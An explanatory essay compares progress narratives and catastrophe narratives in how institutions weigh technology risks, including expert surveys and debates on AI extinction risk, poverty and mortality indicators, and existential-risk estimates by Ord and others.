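# Progress narratives and catastrophe narratives in how institutions prioritize technology risk

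## What narratives are and how institutions choose among risks

Progress narratives and catastrophe narratives are two kinds of account that people use to influence how governments, international bodies and charitable foundations deal with the risks of technology. In a progress narrative, people use long-run records, such as life expectancy or the share of people in extreme poverty, to argue that technology and institutions have made life better and can continue to do so. In a catastrophe narrative, they describe a rare, very large and possibly irreversible disaster and argue that decisions should focus on avoiding it. Advocates have set the two against each other in debates over nuclear weapons, genetic engineering and artificial intelligence (AI), often while agreeing on most of the facts.

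Progress and catastrophe narratives compete because no institution can attend to everything. Signé (2026), in *From agenda setting to policy adoption*, starts from the premise that governments face far more problems than they have attention and money for, and that only some of those problems are considered.

Suppose a health ministry has a fixed sum to spend on benchtop DNA synthesisers, machines that assemble short stretches of genetic code. It could put them in district laboratories, which would then make their own diagnostic tests. Officials who ran a trial think this would save about 400 lives a year. Or it could spend the money on screening what people make with the machines, because a skilled and malicious user might one day assemble part of a dangerous virus. The advisers who want screening put the chance of a laboratory-made epidemic at 1 in 1,000 a year, think it would kill a million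 people, and expect screening to halve the chance. (The figures are invented.) An official arguing for the laboratories will probably bring a chart of falling child deaths and say that spreading tools like this caused the decline. An adviser arguing for screening will describe the epidemic and add that later progress could not undo the deaths.

### Stories, frames and numbers

Both speakers are telling a story in a fairly strict sense. Political scientists who use the Narrative Policy Framework to study stories in policymaking look for a setting, characters (usually heroes, villains and victims), a plot and a moral. In the official's story, the setting is a century of falling mortality, the heroes are the people who built and spread the tools, and the moral is to send out the machines. In the adviser's story, the villain is a malicious user, the victims are the whole population, and the moral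 is to screen first. Research using the framework has mostly covered the United States, though. Schlaufer, Kuenzler and colleagues (2022), in *The Narrative Policy Framework*, reviewed 124 empirical studies that used it. Of the 106 that covered a single country, 74 covered the United States.

A frame is smaller than a narrative. It presents an issue by selecting some of its features, and so suggests what the problem is and who should act. According to Entman's *Framing* (1993), people who frame an issue define a problem, diagnose its causes, pass moral judgement and suggest a remedy. His example is the Cold War frame in American news, in which a civil war abroad was the problem, communist rebels the cause, atheistic aggression the moral charge, and American support for the other side the remedy.

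To show the force of frames, he cites an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. One would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-third chance of saving everybody and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. The certain option was chosen by 72%. The experimenters then described the same two programmes by their deaths: either 400 people die for certain, or there is a one-third chance that nobody dies and a two-thirds chance that all 600 do. With this wording, 22% chose the certain option.

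An indicator is a regularly measured quantity that people use to track a condition, such as child mortality. Davis, Kingsbury and Merry (2012), in *Indicators as a Technology of Global Governance*, define it more narrowly as a named and ranked set of data that simplifies something complicated so that people can compare countries or years. In their example, a census table of age groups becomes an indicator when someone divides the number of children and over-65s by the number of people in between and calls the result a "dependency ratio", a name that suggests the young and old are a burden on everyone else. Davis and colleagues argue that indicators often contain an unstated theory of what a good society is. They also describe how people drop doubts about figures as they pass them up an organisation, so that a minister sees fewer caveats than the clerk who compiled the figures did.

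This both helps and weakens the official's argument. Child deaths happen every year and somebody counts them, so a chart of them exists, but nobody can chart epidemics that have not occurred.

The adviser is worried about a tail risk, which is the risk of rare, extreme losses. How much the tail matters depends on the kind of loss. *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014) distinguishes thin-tailed harms from fat-tailed ones. Heart attacks are thin-tailed. The yearly total comes from many small events, and it is practically impossible for one day to account for 99% of it. In a fat-tailed domain, one event can outweigh all the others combined. The laboratories would save lives at roughly the same rate each year, whereas the epidemic, if it happened, would cause nearly all its deaths at once.

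Before anyone compares the two proposals, somebody has to put them on the ministry's agenda, the short list of issues it is actively considering at a given time. A problem can exist for years without getting there. *Agenda-setting*, a textbook chapter on policymaking in the European Union, examines why the Union took up obesity in 2005, when the health problems had been plain long before. An issue needs attention before an institution will act on it, though attention does not guarantee action. Salience, meaning how important people judge an issue to be compared with others, can help it get that attention. (Entman uses the same word for how noticeable or memorable a piece of information is in a text.) Salience is easy to confuse with the seriousness of a risk. Most people would call the safety of nuclear power stations important, yet in a quiet year hardly anyone would name it as the country's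 main problem.

### Claims, frames and priorities

Arguments about progress and catastrophe probably go wrong most often when people confuse a factual claim, the frame they put on it and the priority they draw from it. "Child mortality has fallen" and "the chance of an epidemic is 1 in 1,000 a year" are factual claims, and either could be false. "This is how progress happens" and "we are one mistake from disaster" are frames, and a listener can reject one as misleading without disputing the figures. "Fund the laboratories first" is a priority, and it doesn't follow from any claim or frame without further premises about what the money would achieve and what the ministry ought to care about.

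The invented figures show how much those premises matter. A 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a million deaths is an expected loss (probability multiplied by harm) of 1,000 deaths a year. Screening that halves the chance saves an expected 500 lives a year, more than the laboratories' 400. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, the screening saves an expected 50. The ranking therefore depends on a probability that nobody has measured. Even if that probability were known, the official could reasonably prefer saving 400 lives almost for certain to an expected 500 from screening that will very probably save none.

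Together, two surveys of AI researchers show a gap between thinking a risk is possible and naming it as the top worry. AI Impacts, which surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023, reports in its *FAQ* on the survey that the median answer gave at least a 5% chance of extinction or something similar from advanced AI. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) report asking 4,260 researchers in the summer of 2024, in an open question, what one thing worried them most about AI. Only 3% named existential risk, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Malicious use was the most common answer, at 10.6%, followed by misuse and misinformation.

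O'Donovan and colleagues present the 3% as a corrective to the attention that extinction gets. It shows that most researchers would not put extinction first, but not that they think extinction very unlikely, because a person can give it a 5% chance and still worry most about fraud. The 3% is also not as small as it sounds, because the top answer drew barely a tenth of responses. O'Donovan and colleagues object that the 2023 survey, by asking for a probability, treats researchers as forecasters and leaves no room for other ways of seeing the risk. That also seems right, since someone who has never thought about the matter will still write down a number when asked for one.

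### Who is choosing

The institutions that matter here are governments, international bodies such as the World Bank and United Nations agencies, and philanthropic funders, mostly private foundations. They differ in how far ahead they look and whom they answer to. A government answers to voters, legislators and courts, and usually budgets one or a few years at a time. An international body answers to its member states. It tends to work towards targets over a decade or more and to rely on indicators to compare countries and allocate aid. A foundation answers to its trustees and to charity law, so it can support an unpopular cause for twenty years, or drop it quickly, without answering to voters. These are only tendencies. Governments, for example, also plan nuclear waste stores that must last for many thousands of years.

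Accountability affects which reasons are good enough for an institution to act on. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a government acting on a forecast has to explain it to the people who bear the burden, and that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They do not object to companies and other private decision-makers using the same forecasts.

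On this view, a guess that a risk has a 3% probability might be enough for a foundation to act on but not for a ministry. The argument is strongest when a policy restricts people, as a ban on publishing certain AI models would. It is weaker when a policy only involves spending, since governments regularly fund speculative research, though they still owe taxpayers an explanation.

### What "low-probability" can mean

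People routinely describe the disasters in catastrophe narratives as low-probability, and the phrase covers situations that have little in common.

A low probability is sometimes a measured frequency. Insurers know how often drivers crash because they have records of many similar drivers. Estimates of asteroid risk extend this method. Nobody has recorded a civilisation-ending impact, but astronomers have observed thousands of small ones and can extrapolate from the relation between an impact's energy and its frequency. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would have to be to wreck agriculture worldwide.

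Sometimes it means that an informed person or panel has judged the event unlikely and given it a small probability. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss a forecasting tournament from late 2022 whose participants spent months trying to persuade one another. The median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median among forecasters with strong track records was 0.38%. Individual estimates varied much more, with a quarter of the AI experts saying 12% or more and a quarter of the forecasters giving figures close to zero.

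"Low probability" can also describe a probability that nobody can estimate, which people call low because the event has never happened or because it sounds like fiction. Narayanan and Kapoor put AI extinction in this category. There are no past cases to count and no theory comparable to asteroid physics. They argue that a forecaster's record on ordinary questions doesn't help either. If one forecaster always gives the true probability and another does the same but never goes below 1%, the second greatly overstates every one-in-a-million risk. Yet under a standard scoring rule, it would take something like a hundred million forecasts to tell the two apart.

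That is a strong case against relying on any particular estimate, but its implications for policy are less clear. Narayanan and Kapoor say governments should choose measures that help even if the risk is negligible, and should not restrict AI development. A reader replied beneath the essay that if nobody knows the odds, policies should also work when the risk is high. This is a reasonable objection, because being unable to estimate a risk is no reason to treat it as small.

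Whether AI catastrophe is low-probability in any of these senses is disputed. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues questioned 272 experts over three anonymous rounds in late 2025, letting them see one another's reasoning and revise their answers. The panel judged that if organisations and governments carry on as they are, 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each have at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. It gave the highest probability, 21.5%, to AI systems with dangerous capabilities. Neil Thompson, one of the study's leaders, said in the University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026) that people would consider risks this high intolerable in nuclear power or aviation.

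The panel, however, defined a catastrophe as an event causing more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses, a loss that a single severe hurricane can cause. Its estimates can't simply be called ten or fifty times higher than the tournament's, because the two concern different events. Saeri and colleagues say that their figures summarise belief and are not calibrated frequencies.

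Some insiders give high odds of human extinction. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at the AI company Anthropic, put them at over 10% within a decade. According to the same article, a figure like that can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty inside a lab, while the public hears it as a safety alarm. It may well be both. But opening a discussion of AI with the phrase "low-probability, high-impact" already takes a side on how likely catastrophe is.

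### The present-harms critique

A patients' group might ask what the laboratories already do with the genetic data they hold, who agreed to that, and why neither of the ministry's proposals mentions it. These questions reflect the present-harms critique, the view that progress and catastrophe narratives both draw attention away from damage technology is already doing, such as discrimination and surveillance.

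Debates about AI include a well-developed third position alongside the progress and catastrophe narratives. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares a manifesto-like text for each. The investor Marc Andreessen holds that more technology can solve any material problem, while the Machine Intelligence Research Institute warns that superintelligent AI would wipe out humanity. The Distributed AI Research Institute starts from the communities that technology harms and defends their right to refuse a system altogether. Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that all three texts treat the future as more or less fixed unless people adopt the author's remedy, but they acknowledge that it is unclear how such ideas reach policymakers.

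*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) calls job losses, bias and the concentration of computing power observable harms that demand immediate governance. Few people on any side deny that such harms exist, so this claim is stronger than the paper's case for giving them priority. The paper also argues that extinction fears lack evidence because none of their preconditions, such as AI that improves itself, has appeared in sixty years. That argument looks weaker now. By September 2026, Axios was describing great leaps within a single year in AI's autonomy and its ability to speed up AI research. The case for acting on present harms does not depend on dismissing extinction fears.

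It is hard to show that current AI harms should take priority over extinction risk. The editors of *Nature* wanted people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", a line the philosopher Huw Price quotes and disputes in *Big bang, low bar* (2024). Their demand makes sense if the two concerns compete for limited attention. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) challenges that assumption. To establish that talk of extinction is a distraction, a critic would have to show that it causes effects such as more hype and investment, and that those effects draw effort away from addressing current harms. The paper also notes that regulating current harms may reduce extinction risk, in which case the two priorities partly overlap.

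Experiments on members of the public have so far found no such trade-off in what people worry about. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that these findings leave open whether extinction talk shifts funding, expertise and regulators' attention. A ministry could be distracted in this way even if no citizen changed their mind, because nobody put the patients' question on the list.

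## The argument from long-run progress

The health official with the chart of falling child deaths is using an argument that three authors have done the most to spread. Hans Rosling, a Swedish professor of public health, set up the Gapminder foundation with his son and daughter-in-law and became famous for lively talks about statistics. Their book *Factfulness* came out in 2018, a year after he died. Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, published *Enlightenment Now* the same year and credited gains like these to reason, science and humanism. Max Roser, who teaches at Oxford, started the website Our World in Data in 2011, which has many long-run charts that Pinker uses. Bergh (2024), in *Blir världen fortfarande bättre?*, a Swedish essay on whether the world is still improving, calls the 2010s a good decade for the small genre of books about things getting better.

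Put together, their argument has four steps:

1. Human wellbeing has risen enormously over the past two centuries.
2. Knowledge, technology and the institutions that spread them caused the rise.
3. People underrate the rise, because news favours sudden bad events over slow good ones.
4. So policy should continue what has worked and distrust alarm.

Pinker comes closest to accepting all four steps. Rosling and Roser accept the first three, but both worry about catastrophe more than the fourth implies.

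### How much better, and by what measure

The evidence that life has improved is strong, and child survival is the strongest part of it. *Mortality in the past* (Roser, 2023) reports that about half of all newborns once died in childhood and that 96% now survive it. *The short history of global living conditions* (Roser, 2016) gives similar long-run data for poverty and literacy.

| Indicator | Earlier value | Latest value | Source |
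|---|---|---|---|
| People in extreme poverty | nearly 80% (1820) | under 10% (2019) | Roser |
| People who can read | 10% (1820) | 87% (2019) | Roser |
| Children who die before age five | about 43% (1800) | about 4% | Roser |
| Children who die before age 15 | about half | 4.4% (2021) | Our World in Data |
| People living on less than $10 a day | 72% (a decade earlier) | 62% | Our World in Data |

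Not everything has kept improving. By United Nations estimates, global life expectancy rose from about 46 years in 1950 to 73 in 2023, but it fell by more than a year during the covid pandemic before recovering. The share of people who are undernourished rose after the mid-2010s and by 2024 had not returned to its low. In 2022, deaths in war, the subject of an earlier book by Pinker, reached their highest level since the Rwandan genocide of 1994. Pinker has not changed his mind, and in an interview with McRedmond (2025) for *How the world left Steven Pinker behind*, he stressed that the world was not sliding back into the dark ages.

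The argument's first step is most open to dispute on extreme poverty. The starting value is uncertain because nobody ran household surveys in 1820. An earlier chart on Roser's site, using a poverty line of $1.90 a day, put the 1820 figure at 94.4%. The anthropologist Jason Hickel argued in 2019 that only the figures since 1981 rest on proper surveys and that $1.90 is far too little to count as an escape from poverty. Roser partly agrees about the line, and his site also reports that 85% of people live below $30 a day, roughly the poverty line in a rich country. The share of people in poverty seems to have fallen at any of the usual lines, but the size of the fall depends a great deal on which line a speaker picks.

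The decline in extreme poverty may also stall. According to Our World in Data, the poorest people now live in countries that have achieved no economic growth. Much of the earlier decline came from fast growth in places like China, and that growth can't lift the same people out of poverty again.

### What caused the gains

Roser attributes falling poverty mostly to economic growth and higher productivity. The case that technology improved child survival is about as strong as historical explanations get, since vaccines, clean water and antibiotics all work by known mechanisms. The role of institutions is harder to establish because the word covers stock exchanges, trade unions, public health departments and international treaties, so people who agree that institutions caused progress can still disagree about which ones did.

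Critics on the left think the popular version of the argument implicitly credits markets for progress. In These Times' *Why You Shouldn’t Listen to Self-Serving Optimists* points out that Bill Gates gave *Factfulness* to every American college graduate who wanted it, that the Swedish financier Peter Wallenberg Jr. did something similar for school leavers, and that the message suits people who have done well out of the present order. This is a fair explanation of why the book reached so many readers, but it has no bearing on whether child mortality fell, or why.

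Christian Berggren makes a more useful objection in Quillette's *The One-Sided Worldview of Hans Rosling* (2018), which is that *Factfulness* treats social change as an automatic result of income. His counterexample is birth rates. Iran went from more than six children per woman in 1984 to fewer than two fifteen years later, after the state paid for cheap contraceptives and made sex education compulsory for engaged couples. Niger cut child mortality by two-thirds from the 1980s, but its birth rate went up. If he is right, a government that waited for growth to lower birth rates would have neglected the kind of measures Iran took.

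His wider complaint about population has held up less well. He cited researchers who gave only a 30% chance that world population would stabilise this century, and accused the Roslings of unwarranted calm. In its 2024 projections, the United Nations estimated an 80% chance that population would peak this century.

### Whether people underrate the gains

Roser illustrates how newspapers can miss steady progress. On an average day in the past decade, a newspaper could have reported that the number of people living on more than $10 a day had risen by a quarter of a million since the day before. No newspaper did, because the same had been true the previous day.

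In 2017 Gapminder tried to measure the misunderstanding by commissioning online polls of about 12,000 people in 14 rich countries. There were twelve questions with three possible answers each, so guessing would give four right answers on average. The respondents averaged 2.2, and 15% got every question wrong, which a guesser would do less than 1% of the time. Only 9% chose the right answer when asked what had happened to the share of people in extreme poverty over 20 years. That figure ranged from 25% in Sweden and Norway to 2% in Hungary. In Gapminder's *The Sustainable Development Misconceptions Study 2020*, people in four Nordic countries averaged 3.2 right answers out of 18, when guessing would have given 6.

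Gapminder is right that people who score well below chance must believe something false, since people who know nothing would score about as well as guessers. But the evidence for which false belief they hold depends on the questions, and the choice of questions is open to criticism. The 2017 survey had a thirteenth question, about what climate experts expect, which 87% answered correctly. Gapminder left it out of the results because it had found no great ignorance there. Including it would raise the average to about 3.1 out of 13, still below the 4.3 expected from guessing. But the correct answer to that question was bad news, so someone who always picks the gloomiest option would get it right while doing badly on most of the other twelve.

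So the surveys are decent evidence that people in rich countries assume the worst about global development, but weak evidence that they are too gloomy about the world as a whole, because pessimistic guesses would be correct on a different set of questions. Those questions could cover trends that Berggren's Quillette essay says *Factfulness* leaves out. The book has many graphs of bad things declining and none of a bad thing increasing. It charts oil spills and hunger but not ocean plastic or obesity. The ecologist Frank Götmark suggests asking how many fewer babies per woman it would take for the population in 2100 to be the same as in 2018. The answer is half a baby, which he thinks would surprise people and might make them act.

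Gapminder's explanation for the errors is also a guess. In its 2020 study, it says people "probably" go wrong because they see similar media images of the rest of the world. Outdated schoolbooks would explain the errors equally well. Rosling noticed that his audiences' picture of rich and poor countries dated from the 1960s, and someone with that picture would fail the test even if they never watched the news. There is some evidence that teaching helps. The share of Swedes who answered a question about vaccination correctly rose from 8% to 27%, and 46% of those who got it right credited Rosling or Gapminder. But Rosling was a celebrity in Sweden, his home country, and 27% is still below what guessing would produce.

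Current Affairs' *Why 'Factfulness' Cannot Save Us* (2021) criticizes Rosling's "fact-based worldview" for combining statistics with an entire perspective. The distinction between a claim and a frame applies again here, since a person can score twelve out of twelve on Rosling's quiz and still think that the decline of wildlife is the main story of the century.

### From the record to policy

Even if life has improved because of technology and institutions, and most people haven't noticed, it doesn't follow that policy should distrust alarm. Some of this progress happened because people were alarmed and acted. Berggren mentions that the ozone layer stopped thinning in the 1990s thanks to the Montreal Protocol, a binding treaty that governments signed after scientists warned them. Continuing what has worked would include listening to warnings like that one. A later section takes up the separate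 question of whether a good record makes an unprecedented disaster less likely.

Rosling's views are hard to use against catastrophe narratives. In the chapter of *Factfulness* on the "urgency instinct", he describes working as a young doctor in Mozambique in 1981 during an outbreak of a paralysing disease. The mayor of a nearby city asked whether to block the road in case the disease was infectious, and Rosling agreed that he should. Women and children who needed to reach the market took boats instead, and drowned when the boats capsized. The disease turned out not to be infectious. The experience left him with a lifelong fear of drastic action under pressure. Yet in the same chapter he names five global dangers that he thinks people should worry about: a pandemic, financial collapse, world war, climate change and extreme poverty. A pandemic began within two years of the book's publication.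 Rosling wants people to approach these dangers with better data and cooler heads, which is quite different from distrusting alarm in general.

In *The Future Is Vast* (2022), Roser estimates that some 100 trillion people could be born if humanity lasts about as long as a typical mammal species, and argues that preventing extinction is therefore one of the most important things people alive today can do. Later that year he wrote that AI could transform the world as deeply as earlier technological revolutions, and complained that work on AI safety received a tiny fraction of the money spent on speeding up its development.

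Roser sums up his outlook in three statements that he says are true at once: the world is awful, the world is much better, and the world can be much better. It is awful in that 5.9 million children still die every year. He sees the long-run data as evidence that deliberate effort works, which is as good a reason to work on preventing engineered pandemics as to provide malaria nets. The data show that past work has reduced problems, but not which problem a ministry should fund next.

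### Pinker on the cost of alarm

Pinker's argument against alarm, in the chapter of *Enlightenment Now* on existential threats, barely depends on the charts. He makes three main points. First, false alarms waste money, and his leading example is the roughly $100 billion spent worldwide on the year 2000 bug. Second, talk of doom leads to fatalism. He cites a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries in which most of those who thought our way of life would probably end within a century agreed that the world's future looks grim, so people should focus on looking after themselves and those they love. Third, he argues that a probability assigned to an event that can't be repeated only measures the assessor's confidence.

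The fatalism point is weaker than it looks, because a survey taken once can't show whether pessimism made people withdraw. The same survey, by Melanie Randle and Richard Eckersley, also found that almost 80% of respondents agreed that people need to transform their worldview and way of life to create a better future, which doesn't suggest resignation. Experiments, which come later, are a better test. Even if the effect is real, *Enlightened concerns of tomorrow*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Pinker offers no way to weigh the psychological harm of alarm against the catastrophe that the alarm is about. A small rise in gloom would be worth accepting for a real reduction in the risk of nuclear war.

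The waste argument also has a gap. Money spent on preventing a disaster is wasted only if the disaster was very unlikely or the spending was useless, and the dispute was about whether AI catastrophe is very unlikely. In *Why Can't Steven Pinker and AI Safety Altruists Get Along?*, Freitas-Groff (2018), who shares much of Pinker's outlook, couldn't see how a few people working on the problem could do serious harm.

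The harshest critic was the philosopher Émile Torres, whose *A detailed critique of one section* (2018) accuses the chapter of cherry-picking, misquotation and ignoring contrary evidence. One example is a line about the seductions of apocalyptic thinking, which Pinker took from Eric Zencey. Zencey told Torres that the words were accurate but out of context, and that he did fear ecological disaster. After Torres repeated the charges in the magazine Salon, the biologist Jerry Coyne replied on his blog, Why Evolution Is True, in *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon’s hit piece on Enlightenment Now* (2019), that they were mostly about quotations and didn't dispute the data on progress. Coyne was right, but this doesn't help the chapter, because its conclusions about existential risk never rested on those data.

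In 2018 Pinker compared fear of AI to the year 2000 bug. In a statement reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), he called discussions of AI as an existential threat "unmoored" from evolutionary biology, psychology and the history of technology, and described them as chains of dubious assumptions. In September 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander, a co-author of a widely read scenario in which AI exterminates humanity, challenged him to a public debate. Pinker declined, and replied in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026) that the dangers of AI are real, but that most of the doom scenarios are "preposterous" and dwelling on them may be counterproductive. He argues that an intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observing and experimenting, so it is a mistake to picture intelligence as a ladder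 to omniscience.

*An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (Alexander, 2026) reviews Pinker's forecasts. In 2022 Pinker doubted that larger models would overcome GPT-3's failures with simple sums, and in 2023 he doubted that AI would improve exponentially. GPT-4 could do the sums, and a later OpenAI model solved the Navier-Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. Alexander has clearly won the argument about how far AI would improve. This should lower trust in Pinker's sense of what machines won't do, but it leaves open whether a very capable system would set out to harm people. Pinker replied in November with a much longer essay, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026), which disputes Alexander's estimate that the chance of AI wiping out humanity is between one in five and one in three. He dismisses such figures as "moods with decimal points", a phrase picked out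 in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026).

In Robbins's satirical account, both men think that AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it without banning it. If so, they disagree mostly about how much of the world's worry the extreme case deserves, and Pinker has moved some distance from the comparison with the year 2000 bug.

### Andreessen's duty to accelerate

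People often put Marc Andreessen in the same camp, because his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) also starts from the good that technology has done. Unlike Pinker, Rosling and Roser, he argues that society has a moral duty to speed technology up deliberately. He calls deaths that a delayed AI could have prevented a form of murder.

Pinker thinks people who warn of doom are wasting attention, while Andreessen thinks they are killing people. Andreessen lists existential risk, the precautionary principle and sustainability among the ideas he regards as the enemy. He also lists the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals, which Gapminder used as the basis for its 2020 quiz. Rosling, by contrast, spent his career with public health agencies and wanted governments to do more of what they did well. The long-run indicators don't particularly support Andreessen's view, because literacy and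 child survival improved in a period when governments also licensed medicines, banned dangerous products and inspected factories. He needs a further argument that regulation slowed the gains more than it prevented harm. That is probably true of some regulations, but the charts can't show which.

### What the indicators leave out

The most serious objection to this approach is that its indicators omit harms, including damage to the things that progress depends on. The Consilience Project, a group that publishes essays on threats to civilisation, gives leaded petrol as an example. In 1921 the chemist Thomas Midgley found that a lead compound stopped engines knocking. Cars ran better, but for a century they spread a nerve poison that is most harmful to children. The last country to sell leaded petrol for cars banned it in 2021. By one estimate, lead exposure caused 5.5 million deaths from heart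 disease in 2019 alone, and by another, pollution of all kinds causes 9 million deaths a year. The Consilience essay argues that cases like this are typical, and that a change should count as progress only after its side effects are taken into account.

This objection is partly wrong. Life expectancy figures already include deaths from pollution, such as that of someone who dies of lead poisoning at 60, and they rose anyway. Progress writers can fairly answer that the gains they report are net of every death pollution has caused so far. But the headline charts barely reflect lost intelligence, chronic illness, or the suffering of farmed animals, which Freitas-Groff thinks has clearly increased.

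The part of the criticism that holds up is that the harms of growth can arrive later than its benefits. Life expectancy and poverty rates measure how people are doing this year. They can improve while the resources behind them run down, just as a company can report rising income while it sells off its machinery. Berggren's Quillette essay draws on research into the Great Acceleration, the steep rise since about 1950 in energy use, fertiliser use and transport. Carbon dioxide, ocean acidity and the loss of tropical forest rose in the same decades, which also supply most of the good news in *Factfulness*. Iron production rose from 110 million tons in 1940 to 1,100 million in 2015. Berggren estimates that if everyone reached the Roslings' upper income levels and consumption kept growing as it has, resource use and emissions would rise eight- to ten-fold. This is a crude extrapolation, since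 rich countries have cut some kinds of pollution while they grew. But carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, so a good deal of the harm from present growth will show up in the indicators long after the benefits.

Progress writers could include these costs, because the data exist. Roser's own site publishes charts of emissions and threatened species alongside those on child mortality.

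## The argument for putting rare catastrophes first

Pollution and resource loss build up over decades, so governments have some chance to notice and change course, but catastrophe narratives are about damage that might leave no such chance. The German sociologist Ulrich Beck set out an early one in *Risk Society*, published in English in 1992. According to Nathan and Hyams (2021) in *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, Beck held that rapid technological advance had given humanity the ability to do great damage, and that this had started a new era. He called it "reflexive" modernity because societies now had to cope with dangers of their own making.

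Unlike Beck, who gave no odds, the astronomer Martin Rees estimated in *Our Final Hour* (2003) that civilisation had no better than a fifty-fifty chance of surviving the century. A year later Richard Posner, an American judge known for applying economics to law, asked in *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* why societies do so little about such risks. He blamed culture, psychology and the lack of a world government. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had introduced the field's main term, existential risk, in a 2002 paper. Toby Ord, who worked with Bostrom at Oxford, estimated the probabilities of these risks in *The Precipice* (2020). Ord dates the dangerous period from the first atomic bomb test in 1945 and expects it to last a few centuries at most, because humanity will either learn restraint or succumb to catastrophe.

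### Catastrophic and existential risk

A global catastrophic risk is a risk of serious harm to human wellbeing on a worldwide scale. That definition is loose, so researchers who want to estimate the risk have to pick a threshold. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, the economist Ezra Karger says his team set the threshold at the death of at least 10% of the world's population within five years.

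In 2002, Bostrom defined an existential risk as the risk of an outcome that would either wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Ord defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's long-term potential".

Suppose a pandemic kills one person in ten everywhere, more than 800 million people, and the survivors rebuild within a few generations. This is a global catastrophe but not an existential one, because humanity recovers. Now suppose that people live in fair and sustainable societies for the next billion years without major technological progress. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, point out that Bostrom's definition makes this an existential catastrophe, even though no one dies from it. Bostrom thinks humanity fails if it never reaches "technological maturity", roughly the greatest feasible control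 over nature. Cremer and Kemp expect most people to find it odd to class that future with extinction through nuclear war, and they are surely right. Ord's definition avoids some of this oddity because it doesn't specify what humanity's potential is, but two people can then agree that a risk is existential and mean different things.

Proponents argue that institutions should give rare catastrophes higher priority than they do now. They reason that a global catastrophe would cause immense and, in the worst cases, irreversible loss, and that technology is making such events more likely. In their view, nobody can learn to prevent these events by trial and error, because the first failure may leave no chance to try again, and markets and elections supply too little prevention.

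### How large the loss would be

People disagree about how much worse extinction would be than a disaster with survivors. Bostrom and Ord give great weight to people who have not been born. Cremer and Kemp report some of the population estimates behind this view. One researcher's low estimate is 10 thousand trillion future people if humanity stays on Earth. One of Bostrom's figures is a 1 followed by 58 zeros if our descendants spread through space and run simulated minds.

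On the low estimate, cutting the chance of extinction by one in a billion is worth ten million lives, so a project with almost no chance of success could outrank a vaccination programme. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) object that multiplying even a 1% chance by endless generations makes the rights of people alive today look trivial. Most philosophers do not share the moral theory behind this multiplication, total utilitarianism, which aims to maximise the sum of wellbeing. Cremer and Kemp cite a survey in which 23.6% accepted consequentialism, the broader family of views that judge acts by their results.

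The best reply is to drop the multiplication and count only people alive now. There are eight billion of them, and their deaths matter on any moral view, so a 1% chance of losing them all within a century is reason enough to act. But if only the living count, extinction is about ten times as bad as a disaster that kills a tenth of them, and existential risk loses most of its special status. The public may not mind, since Nathan and Hyams mention survey work suggesting that people do not regard the end of humanity as a uniquely bad catastrophe.

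### Whether technology is raising the odds

This premise rests mostly on Ord's estimates for the next hundred years. He puts the risk of existential catastrophe at about 1 in 10,000 from natural events such as asteroids, 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics and 1 in 10 from AI. His total is 1 in 6, nearly all of it from technologies that did not exist in 1900.

These numbers are judgements, as Ord acknowledges. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* quotes his warning that their purpose is "to show the right order of magnitude". But people dispute the order of magnitude itself. James Fodor, whose *Critical review of 'The Precipice'* (2020) attacks the one-in-six figure, puts the risk of extinction from AI at 0.0005%, 20,000 times lower than Ord's figure for existential catastrophe from AI. Amanda Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction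 math*, objects, much as Pinker does, that a percentage makes a guess sound scientific.

Her complaint is fair, but the premise requires only that human-made risks be larger than natural ones, and the sceptics mostly agree with Ord about that. In the 2022 forecasting tournament that Narayanan and Kapoor discuss, the skilled forecasters judged extinction by 2100 to be 17 times as likely from nuclear weapons, and nearly 90 times as likely from AI, as from causes that humans play no part in.

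Technology also protects people, which makes its net effect on risk harder to judge. *The Precipice revisited* (Ord, 2024) argues that the covid pandemic exposed weak global institutions but also spurred better vaccines, while Russia's invasion of Ukraine raised the risk of nuclear war. The biological knowledge that lets people build a virus also lets them design a vaccine quickly. The case that total risk has risen since 1945 still seems strong, mainly because nothing comparable to a vaccine protects people from nuclear weapons.

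### Learning without a second try

Engineers made aircraft safer by investigating crashes and applying the lessons to the aircraft still flying. That method would fail for an event that killed most of humanity, because there might be nobody left to investigate it.

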